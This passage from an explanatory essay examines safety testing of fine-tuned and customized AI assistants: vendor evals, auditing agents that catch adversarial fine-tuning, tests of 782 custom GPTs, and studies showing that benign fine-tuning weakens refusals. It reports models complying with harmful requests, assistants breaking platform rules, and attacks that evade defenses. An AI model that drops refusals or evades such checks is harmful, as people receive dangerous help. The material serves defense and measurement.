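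Testing the trained model has caused different problems. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on an old dataset to plan data analysis had passed, but a new model trained on the same data then failed. The settings were identical, including the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. A reply said that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying.

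Some jobs failed because the test itself, labeled "refusals_v3" in OpenAI's error messages, broke down. In February 2026, the customer who started the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* posted a log of a job that had trained for 47 minutes and produced a model. The test then hit an internal error, OpenAI's system retried it, and the job failed after the third attempt. Other customers reported the same error with completely different data.

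Customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got the same assurance about an update. One of them reported that new jobs were still failing, and was later asked for the job's number so that support could investigate. In May 2026, *`refusals_v3` moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reported three more failed jobs across two models. The customer who posted it said that February's failures had ended without an official explanation and asked whether a model could be used if the test had never finished, but nobody had replied.

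Holding back an untested model is the safe choice. But to a non-expert, a job that failed because the test crashed looks much like one that failed because the model is unsafe. The builder should wait and try again after a crash, but if the model is unsafe, retrying the same data until it passes is a bad idea.

A vague rejection can also lead a builder to make the data worse. Suppose one of the clinic's letters came from a patient who had taken too many tablets on purpose, and the clinic's reply urged her to get help at once. If Microsoft rejects the file for self-harm, the receptionist's easiest fix is to delete that letter, which may be the best example of caution in the set. A user in the February thread said that OpenAI's file screen can similarly reject a file for including the refusals that would help the model pass the later test. Patients' letters are also full of personal details,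 and a Microsoft troubleshooting list, reproduced in a third-party directory, gives training data dense in such details as a cause of safety blocks at deployment.

OpenAI seems to have known about the false rejections for some time. In a 2024 thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a person who appears to work at OpenAI wished for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not" and said the company was working on it.

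### When the file is harmless and the model is not

False rejections waste builders' time and money, but passing a file that weakens the model is the more serious safety error. A file screen rates the text of the examples, and most of the clinic's letters concern opening hours and blood tests, so an accurate screen would pass them. But Stanford HAI warned that harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, and even a perfect screen for harmful content would miss this damage. Determined attackers have also got past file screening.

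Supporters of vendor checks can reply that vendors test the trained model because harmless-looking data can make it less safe. The test measures what the model does, whatever the cause. If training on 400 polite letters has made the model more likely to explain how to alter a prescription, the vendor can find out by asking it how to alter one.

The forum thread *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs* shows what this might look like from the builder's side. A customer had trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then used direct preference optimization with the same 1,000 answers as the preferred ones and another 1,000 as the rejected ones. The file passed OpenAI's screen, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. The customer found nothing wrong with the data and was baffled. The block may have been a false alarm. But if the training had accidentally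 weakened the model's refusals, OpenAI would have been right to block it, and the customer would have been just as baffled.

The reply is good for refusals, provided the test covers the right topics and the threshold is low enough. It is weaker for overconfidence because neither company's list of categories includes calibration. A confident mistake about fasting can therefore pass these tests as easily as it passes a moderation filter. OpenAI's "advice" category covers advice that violates its policies, which such a mistake may not do.

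Chance also affects the result, because a model close to the limit can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. That could explain why the customer's old dataset stopped passing, although OpenAI may equally have changed the test.

### Agents that audit a training job

In a fixed test, every model gets the same questions, whatever data the builder trained it on. An expert with more time would read the training file first and choose questions to suit it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to automate that work in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditing agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, had software tools for investigating a training job and had to rate the job's risk from 0 to 10.

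The agent could read single examples from the training file or get a summary of the whole file, which helps when a few bad examples are mixed in with thousands of good ones. It could ask the original model and the trained model the same question and compare their answers. It could also write and run short programs, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to something it had noticed in the file.

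The researchers gave it 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from harmful jobs based on published attacks, all of which had evaded existing defenses. The other five came from harmless jobs, including two general sets of helpful answers, some protein data and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. Auditors of this kind have to balance catching harmful jobs against accusing innocent ones, so the researchers reported how many harmful jobs the agent caught at several rates of false alarm:

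| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, both models and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten agents' reports reviewed by another agent, with file and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

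With all its tools and a cutoff of 9 out of 10, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The standard benchmark, the closest equivalent here to a vendor's fixed test, caught 19.4% at the same rate of false alarms. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the researchers chose attacks that evade ordinary tests. A fixed test may do better against accidental damage, which isn't designed to avoid detection.

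Even if the agent wrongly flags only 1% of harmless jobs, its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 training jobs a month and 100 of them are harmful. The agent would catch about 56 of those and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A vendor that automatically blocked every flagged job would draw more complaints from customers. Its staff could instead review the 155 flagged jobs, which is manageable and uses the expertise that the case for vendor checks relies on. The 1% figure is rough because it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless jobs.

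What counts as a false alarm also depends on the audit's purpose. Egler and colleagues wanted to catch attackers, so they classed all five ordinary jobs as harmless and counted any high score for one of them as a mistake. But some of those scores were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. The researchers also point out that ordinary training on Alpaca, a general set of helpful answers, can interfere with a model's safeguards. They found that extra tools helped the agent detect these borderline cases, which raised its scores for some of the harmless jobs.

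A high score of that kind could be a success for a clinic that wants to know whether training on its letters has damaged the model. The study therefore can't provide a detection rate for accidental damage. Measuring that rate would require a set of ordinary training jobs sorted by how much they weakened the model's refusals, whatever the builder intended. The researchers call subtle, unintended weakening an unsolved challenge. They also concede that a strong auditor can get a harmful answer even from a harmless model, so one bad answer doesn't prove that the training caused it. Asking the original model the same question helps to show whether the training was responsible.

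Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of model already mattered in 2025. With access to the file and both models, Sonnet caught 20.3% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. The researchers also note that each investigation ran for only about 20 steps, and that the cost would have to fall before vendors could use such agents routinely.

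Even a better auditor would examine the model on the day training ended. It could test the model with made-up instructions, but it couldn't predict that the receptionist would add "Always answer, never send people elsewhere" a week later.

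## The case for testing every customized assistant

A test of the finished assistant would catch the receptionist's new sentence, because the tester types into the same window as her patients. People who favor this approach argue that safety is a property of the whole assistant, because the model, the vendor's standing text, the builder's instructions, the retrieved passages, and any filters all affect what a patient reads. A good test result for the aligned model is therefore only weak evidence that the clinic's assistant is safe.

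*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) argues from experience for testing every customized assistant. The researchers work for GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and tested two public-facing chatbots. The two responded quite differently, which the researchers attributed to differences in configuration and context. The chatbots may have used different models, so the results are better evidence that assistants differ than that builders' changes cause the differences. The tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to fix them before release.

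The researchers complain that most safety benchmarks test a model on its own, sometimes with multiple-choice questions unlike anything a user would type. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, likewise finds that tests for particular uses, such as medicine and law, are less developed than tests of general models.

### How a before-and-after test works

The tester first decides what could go wrong with this assistant. Goh and colleagues note that a maker of aircraft parts should worry more about wrong technical answers than hateful language, while the reverse may be true for a companion chatbot. For government chatbots, the risks they chose were undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice and political content. The clinic would put medical advice first.

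The tester then writes the requests. Each should target one risk, so that a failure has a clear meaning, and should sound like something a real user might send. The clinic needs at least three kinds:

- harmful requests, such as how to alter a prescription to get more sedatives
- harmless requests that resemble them, such as what to do after taking a sedative twice by mistake
- urgent cases that the assistant should send to a person, such as the ten-week-old baby with a fever

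The tester sends the same requests to the aligned model and to the customized assistant, each in a fresh conversation. For a custom GPT, the closest equivalent to the aligned model is an ordinary chat with the same underlying model. The tester should turn off saved memory and personal instructions in that chat. Custom GPTs don't use them, so leaving them on could distort the comparison.

People or an LLM judge then label the answers against written criteria. A general moderation filter isn't enough on its own. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm. A kind, sensible answer on the subject would pass the filter but break the owner's rule.

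Suppose the clinic tests 20 requests of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Result | Aligned model | Clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 | 0 |
| Urgent cases not sent to a person | 1 | 9 |

A test of harmful requests alone would have found no change. The third row shows the damage, and the comparison shows that something the clinic added caused it. The receptionist can delete "Always answer, never send people elsewhere" and rerun the test. If the 9 falls back to about 1, that instruction was the cause.

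Goh and colleagues do not set a general passing score because acceptable risk varies by use. They suggest treating the first result as a baseline and reading the failures by hand. An assistant that scores poorly may still be fit to launch if something outside the model, such as a login, reduces the risk. Risk can remain even after a perfect score, since any test covers only a sample of what users might ask.

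Test results also go out of date. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a small edit to an assistant's instructions or sample answers can change behavior unrelated to the edit, and that without repeat tests the builder learns of the change from users. The builder should therefore save the test requests and rerun them all after every edit.

An assistant can change even if its builder edits nothing. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could keep it inside custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI automatically moved the affected GPTs to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model. A clinic that had left its assistant alone since 2025 could have been using a different model by April. OpenAI advises technical customers to run representative requests on both the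 old and new models before they switch, and the same test would make equal sense for a clinic.

### The test of 782 custom GPTs

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested custom GPTs from the GPT Store, OpenAI's public marketplace. They chose three OpenAI rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They searched the store with five keywords per rule, including "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". Their program collected 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 because of technical failures, leaving 782.

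GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT, based on its title and description. Each was a request for something the relevant rule might forbid. The researchers had also tried requests wrapped in role-play or fiction, but they couldn't agree on how to judge the answers. When three of them labeled a trial set of 30 request-and-answer pairs, their agreement was 0.83 on the direct requests and 0.13 on the fictional ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They kept only the direct requests for the main study.

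GPT-4o also served as the judge. Each of OpenAI's rules is only a sentence long, so the researchers expanded them into detailed criteria. Under the rule on companionship, for example, they counted romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language as violations. They checked the judge on only 40 pairs, which one researcher had labeled without seeing its verdicts. The verdicts matched the researcher's labels on 39 of them.

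A GPT failed if even one of its five answers broke a rule. That standard suits the researchers' question of whether a GPT would produce forbidden content at all, but it also means that one wrong flag from the judge is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, independently each time, a GPT that gave five acceptable answers would still fail about 12% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵).

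By this rule, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Because so few cybersecurity GPTs failed, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1.5% of acceptable answers in that category.

The 58.7% figure doesn't apply to custom GPTs in general, because the researchers searched where they expected to find violations. It also doesn't measure how often damage is accidental, since someone who publishes a virtual girlfriend presumably made it on purpose.

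The academic failures look more like accidents. One of the most widely used academic GPTs was advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. One cybersecurity GPT helped with monitoring software for network administration, refused when told that the people being monitored had not consented, and helped again when the request didn't mention consent.

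The test covers platform rules as well as harm. A ghostwritten essay breaks OpenAI's policy, but it is not the kind of dangerous answer most safety training targets, so the 58.7% does not measure compliance with harmful requests in the usual sense. The category closest to an ordinary safety test had the lowest failure rate.

The researchers found at most a very weak link between a GPT's popularity, measured by the number of chats it had hosted, and whether it passed. A marketplace that checked only its most popular assistants would therefore miss many of the violations.

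Writing the requests and judging the answers cost $10.06, or just over a cent per GPT. The researchers estimated that five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25. The vendor could therefore afford to test every published assistant. Testing is harder for outsiders because OpenAI offers no programming interface to custom GPTs. The researchers had to automate the ChatGPT website, which they acknowledge broke OpenAI's terms of service.

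### How much came from the base model

Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same requests to GPT-4 without any customization. They could repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five:

| | GPT-4 passed | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

GPT-4 and the custom GPTs had the same outcome in 93% of cases. GPT-4 failed 362 sets (52.6%) and the custom GPTs failed 382 (55.5%), so customization added about three percentage points to the failure rate. GPT-4 also failed 91% of the sets that the custom GPTs failed. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and got almost identical numbers.

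They conclude that custom GPTs inherit most of their violations from the base model. This supports another reading of the study, in which the choice of model matters more than anything the builder does to it. On that reading, testing hundreds of assistants is inefficient because it finds the same fault 348 times, when the vendor could find it once and fix it for everyone. It would also be unfair to hold builders responsible for behavior they didn't introduce. Goh and colleagues also warn that testing finished applications could shift the burden away from the companies that make the models, and they want it to add to those companies' own tests rather than replace them.

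Supporters of testing every assistant can point to other numbers in the same table. GPT-4 passed 326 sets, and the custom GPTs failed 34 of those, so a pass by GPT-4 would have been misleading for roughly one custom GPT in ten. Some of those changes are probably luck, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second try. But luck should produce about as many changes for the better as for the worse. The table shows 34 for the worse and 14 for the better, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, which suggests that customization did make these assistants somewhat worse on average.

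The one-violation rule may also hide some of the damage from customization. If GPT-4 broke a rule in one answer out of five and the custom GPT broke it in all five, the table shows no change. The researchers did see customization add new behavior to several romantic GPTs, which took on explicit romantic personas or linked to outside companion services, while GPT-4 did neither under comparable requests. The researchers regard this as deliberate steering, so it is little evidence of what customization does by accident.

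Calling the other failures "inherited" is also a little misleading. OpenAI's ban on romantic companions applies to GPTs dedicated to that purpose, and plain ChatGPT isn't one. When GPT-4 writes an essay for a student, its safety training hasn't necessarily failed, since the request may be legitimate. The comparison pools all three categories, and the split might have been different for harmful requests alone.

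Even so, the rival interpretation fits the evidence better for assistants like these. Their builders could change only text and outside connections, and most of the assistants failed on requests that the base model also failed. The study doesn't show whether the same holds after fine-tuning, because custom GPTs don't change the model's weights. It also doesn't show how newer models behave. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the date GPT-4 will also shut down for technical customers.

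### What marketplace review catches

A marketplace is a natural place to test every assistant, because builders must go through it to reach the public. OpenAI promised human and automated review in *Introducing the GPT Store*. But *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots of the kind OpenAI had banned. In a later study, Rodriguez and colleagues used the same search term, and nearly all the romantic GPTs they tested failed.

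The study flagged 459 GPTs, and the researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. The company replied five days later, expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many. Over the following two weeks, seven of the GPTs they had reported disappeared from the store, including ones that offered sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated romantic partners or helped with malicious hacking.

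OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* says the company may automatically check a GPT before its builder can share it more widely or publish it. A builder whose GPT is blocked can change it, keep it private or, in some cases, appeal. Once the GPT is public, the builder can still edit a draft and press "Update" to apply the changes to the live version. OpenAI mentions no new check at that point, so the original check may have covered instructions that the GPT no longer uses.

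The review of plugins, which are replacing custom GPTs, is stricter about edits. To list a plugin in the public directory, a builder uploads a package, fixes any problems that automated checks find and submits it for review. OpenAI requires a new package whenever the builder changes a skill, which contains the instructions. Changes to an outside service the plugin connects to don't require a new package, and eligible ones go live after automated checks. But a clinic that makes a plugin for its own staff has no reason to submit it to a public directory.

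### Testing tools for people who don't write code

OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing platform to close in November, and customers could no longer edit their tests after 31 October. Evals kept tests and results in a web dashboard, whereas its replacement, Promptfoo, needs a configuration file and typed commands. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild tests by hand and advises customers to check any rebuilt LLM judge before relying on it. A programmer could manage this, but it would probably be too difficult for a receptionist.

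Promptfoo is not independent of OpenAI either, since OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring the company behind the tool. The company has promised to maintain its free, open-source tools and keep supporting models from a range of vendors. Goh and colleagues list three other open-source tools, Garak, Inspect and Moonshot, which send requests to an assistant and collect its answers. They recommend giving such tools a programming interface to the complete assistant, which a custom GPT doesn't have. A programmer could copy the clinic's instructions into Promptfoo and run them on one of OpenAI's models, but that would test only part of the assistant, because it would leave out the clinic's documents and ChatGPT's own standing text.

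Builders test a custom GPT by chatting with it in a preview inside ChatGPT. OpenAI is also trying out workspace agents, assistants that a team can make by describing a job. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT helps with testing an agent "until it works the way you expect", but this checks only the jobs a builder has in mind.

Microsoft offers the most developed no-code option for testing. Gilboa (2026) announced it on 31 March in *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available*. A builder can write test questions, upload them in a spreadsheet file, draw them from real conversations or have Copilot Studio generate them. Copilot Studio can generate 10 questions from the assistant's description and instructions, or up to 100 from its documents or topics. The builder chooses how to grade the answers, for instance by overall quality, by required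 keywords or by how closely they match the meaning of a model answer. A table shows whether the assistant passed or failed each question. The builder can save the questions and run them again whenever the instructions or documents change.

Gilboa presents the tool as a way to find out whether an assistant behaves "correctly, consistently, and safely". Microsoft is more careful in its documentation, saying that the evaluation measures correctness and performance, "not AI ethics or safety problems". An assistant could pass every test and still give an inappropriate answer. The questions generated for the clinic would mostly be about opening hours and blood tests, because its documents cover those topics.

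A builder can get closer to a safety test by uploading harmful and urgent requests and writing a custom grader, a set of rules in ordinary language for labeling the answers. According to Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio*, writing a grader takes no code, and the rules can cover an organization's own policies. The receptionist's rule might be that any answer about a baby with a fever must tell the parent to seek medical help at once. For a rough baseline, she could make a second assistant with no documents and minimal instructions, then run the same questions on it. She should export both sets of results, because Microsoft keeps them for only 89 days.

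If the clinic uses ChatGPT, she would have to do all this by hand. With 60 requests, she would paste each into her assistant and into an ordinary chat, then read 120 answers. That might take an afternoon, and she would need to repeat it after each edit or change of model.

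## How far ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, and why

The study of custom GPTs did not test fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly found that aligned models refuse less after training on harmless examples, but how much less depends heavily on the kind of data and the training settings.

### The first measurements

Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a well-meaning customer fine-tunes it (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They trained it on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on both collections and on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions and answers about images. Training made one pass through each collection.

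For the test they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share that got a 5, the most harmful score:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
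| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system instructions. In both models and with every dataset, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model might forget its safety training as it learns the new material, or examples that reward helpfulness might make it less likely to refuse any request. They did not test which was right, and no one else did so on a large scale for three years.

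### 138 fine-tuned models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models. The eight models have 8 to 32 billion weights and come from five families: Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral's Ministral and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. One of the Qwen models is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each fragment of text.

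All five training sets were harmless. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) are instruction-style sets, which pair varied requests with direct, helpful answers. GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style sets, which each cover one narrow task. The researchers trained every model on every set with LoRA, using 1,600 examples and three different seeds, which made 120 versions. They made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two models on the instruction-style sets.

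Each version then received 288 harmful requests. Two LLM judges labeled whether each answer complied, and no person checked their labels. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning.

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The ranges below cover all the seeds and datasets of each style:

| Model | Before training | After instruction-style data | After task-style data |
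|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | 0.3–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% | Not tested |
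| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 41–71% | Not tested |

LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmful compliance by 10 points or more in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Task-style data caused a rise of 10 points or more in only 3 of 42 versions. All three were OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K, which went from answering 1% of the harmful requests to answering between 24% and 36%. It is unclear why training on arithmetic had this effect only on OLMo-2-13B.

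Chance also had a large effect. Versions that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 percentage points apart, and as many as 26. For example, Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca finished at 10%, 13% and 36%. A builder who trains only once has no way of knowing which of these results they got.

The subject of the data seems to matter less than its form. Fine-tuning on MedQA, a medical dataset, didn't weaken refusals, but fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset, did. By that standard the clinic's 400 letters look risky, because patients ask many different questions and the clinic answers each one directly. However, the letters are narrower in range than Alpaca, and none of the five datasets is much like them.

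A few hundred training examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues tested one LoRA run partway through training for each combination of model and dataset. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance was 18 points after 400 examples and 22 points after all 1,600.

### What the model still recognizes

Llama-3.1-8B refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It starts to write a numbered plan after LoRA training on Alpaca, but still refuses after the same training on GSM8K. Neither dataset suggests robbing banks is acceptable. If training on Alpaca had made the model less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, its internal states for the two should be more alike. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple formula that reads one property from a model's internal state.

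As a model reads text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The probe turns the list into a score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers, w is a second list that sets how much each of them counts, and b is a constant. A high s means that the request looks harmful. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They chose w and b on the aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests.
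2. They froze both, so that the probe could not adapt to anything the training changed.
3. They applied the frozen probe to each fine-tuned version, using requests that had played no part in step 1.
4. They compared how far apart the two kinds of request scored before and after fine-tuning.

For the comparison they used

d′ = (average s for harmful requests − average s for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

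and divided d′ in the fine-tuned version by d′ in the aligned model. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as ever.

They took this reading at two places in the input. The first is the end of the user's request, where the model has read all of it. Chat software then adds a few markers to signal that it is the model's turn. The second place is the last of these markers, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

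At the end of the request, the separation in all 138 versions was between 0.97 and 1.13 times the original, even in a Ministral version that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median separation was only 0.38 times the original in versions with weakened refusals, against 0.87 in the rest. In the weakened versions, the gap between the two averages had shrunk to about 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. These two changes account for nearly all of the loss, since together they would reduce the separation to about 0.41 of the original (0.53 / 1.30).

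On a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request sits at 0 and its average harmful request at 1, harmless requests stayed near 0 in every version of the model, but harmful requests moved. The bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and was still 1.01 after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

The shift also matches how the models behaved. Across the 138 versions, those with larger increases in harmful compliance had less separation left just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Within a single version, the harmful requests it answered had moved furthest, to a median of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered requests were still at 0.95.

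This is good evidence against forgetting. The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after reading them, and the distinction weakened only as they moved from reading to answering. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe may partly be detecting differences in style. On requests from collections the probe was not trained on, the weakened versions kept a median of 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The models may therefore also have lost some ability to recognize harmful requests, though much less than they lost in turning that recognition into an answer.

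Training on any set of answers also disturbs the model's internal state at the point where answers begin. To check for this, the researchers built a probe for whether a request was long or short, which has nothing to do with harm. Just before the answer, this probe kept 0.58 of its separation between long and short requests in the weakened versions and 0.72 in the others. The harmfulness probe lost more, and its decline tracked the loss of refusals much more closely.

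A probe shows what information a model's internal state contains, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by pushing the state just before the answer back toward the harmful side and checking whether the refusals return.

Even without a proven cause, a vendor could use the reading to rank several trained versions of one model, since the model only has to process each request once, without writing an answer. But the vendor could not use the same cutoff for every model. Qwen3-32B's reading stayed at or above 0.57 while its harmful compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, whereas some Gemma versions had readings that fell to between 0.42 and 0.50 while their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points.

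### The "safety routing" account

Two months earlier, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had also argued, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that a fine-tuned model still represents harmful content. They proposed that a model learns these representations before any safety training, that safety training teaches it to route them to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing.

Five passes of full fine-tuning on just 100 random Alpaca examples made two models much more likely to answer unsafely. On the requests that Qi and colleagues had assembled, the share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the models on 10,000 refusals beforehand reduced the starting rate to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised it to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

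Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples do the damage by pulling the weights directly against the safety training. When they fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least such pull, its rate of unsafe answers still reached 52.7% under one selection method and 66.7% under another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A vendor could therefore remove the worst examples from a file and leave most of the harm.

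The routing account goes further than the probe study by placing the damage in the model's last layers. Part of the evidence is a measure of sharpness, meaning how strongly a small change to some of the weights could affect the model's refusals:

λ = the largest value, over all directions v, of the average of (g · v)²

Here g is the direction in which changing those weights would most quickly raise the log probability of a refusal, and the average is over 100 harmful requests. After the 100 Alpaca examples, λ rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the equivalent measure for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But the rise in λ may be an effect of weaker refusals rather than their cause. The log probability of a refusal becomes more sensitive to the weights as refusals become less likely, so λ would tend to rise in any model that had stopped refusing.

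Guo and colleagues also copied the aligned model's final-layer state for a harmful request into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for opening with a refusal. They concluded that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but this doesn't follow. A model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state would restore the refusal no matter where the damage had started. Cao and colleagues found that weakened and unweakened versions begin to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which suggests that the damage starts well before the final layer.

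The two studies agree on the more important point, that the model keeps most of its knowledge of what counts as harmful. Guo and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples of refusals undid the damage from 100 harmless examples, and 10 are too few to teach a model that knowledge from scratch.

### Training a model to answer what it would have refused

Neither study explains why some harmless data do so much more damage than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) that the damage depends on the change in behavior that each example requires. An aligned model may refuse a harmless request, perhaps because it resembles a harmful one. If a training example answers that request, the model learns to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then do the same with harmful requests.

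One study compared training sets on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples. It averaged 2.82 after training on equally harmless examples that it had been inclined to refuse, none of which a content filter flagged. After training on openly harmful data, it averaged 4.64.

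In another test, the researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the share of training requests that the model had refused before fine-tuning. As that share rose from 6% to 88% across four sets, the average score rose from 1.07 to 2.03. They trained only once on each set, and the variation between seeds in the 138-model study is a reason for caution about any single increase, but the score rose at every step.

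They also found that a large change isn't enough. If the model can fit the examples by learning a rule that applies only to them, it keeps most of its refusals elsewhere. This might explain why training on arithmetic problems usually does little harm. A model can learn to work through sums when it sees a word problem without changing how it responds to anything else. No such rule fits Alpaca, where the requests have little in common except that every one gets an answer. OLMo-2-13B is a counterexample to this conjecture.

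The proposal can't be the whole explanation, because aligned models refuse very few ordinary requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues found a refusal rate of 2% in one selection of Alpaca examples. Yet fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions that Cao and colleagues trained.

The two sets of results also disagree. An average of 1.13 means that at most 13% of the answers scored above 1, but Cao and colleagues found that the same model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data, different training settings and a somewhat different list of requests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

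Under the proposal, some of the clinic's most useful letters count as risky. For example, an aligned model might refuse a question from a patient who has taken a sedative twice by mistake, but the clinic's letter answers it. A file screen would pass that letter, but a vendor could run the patients' letters through the aligned model before training and count how many it refuses.

### When the training answers are wrong

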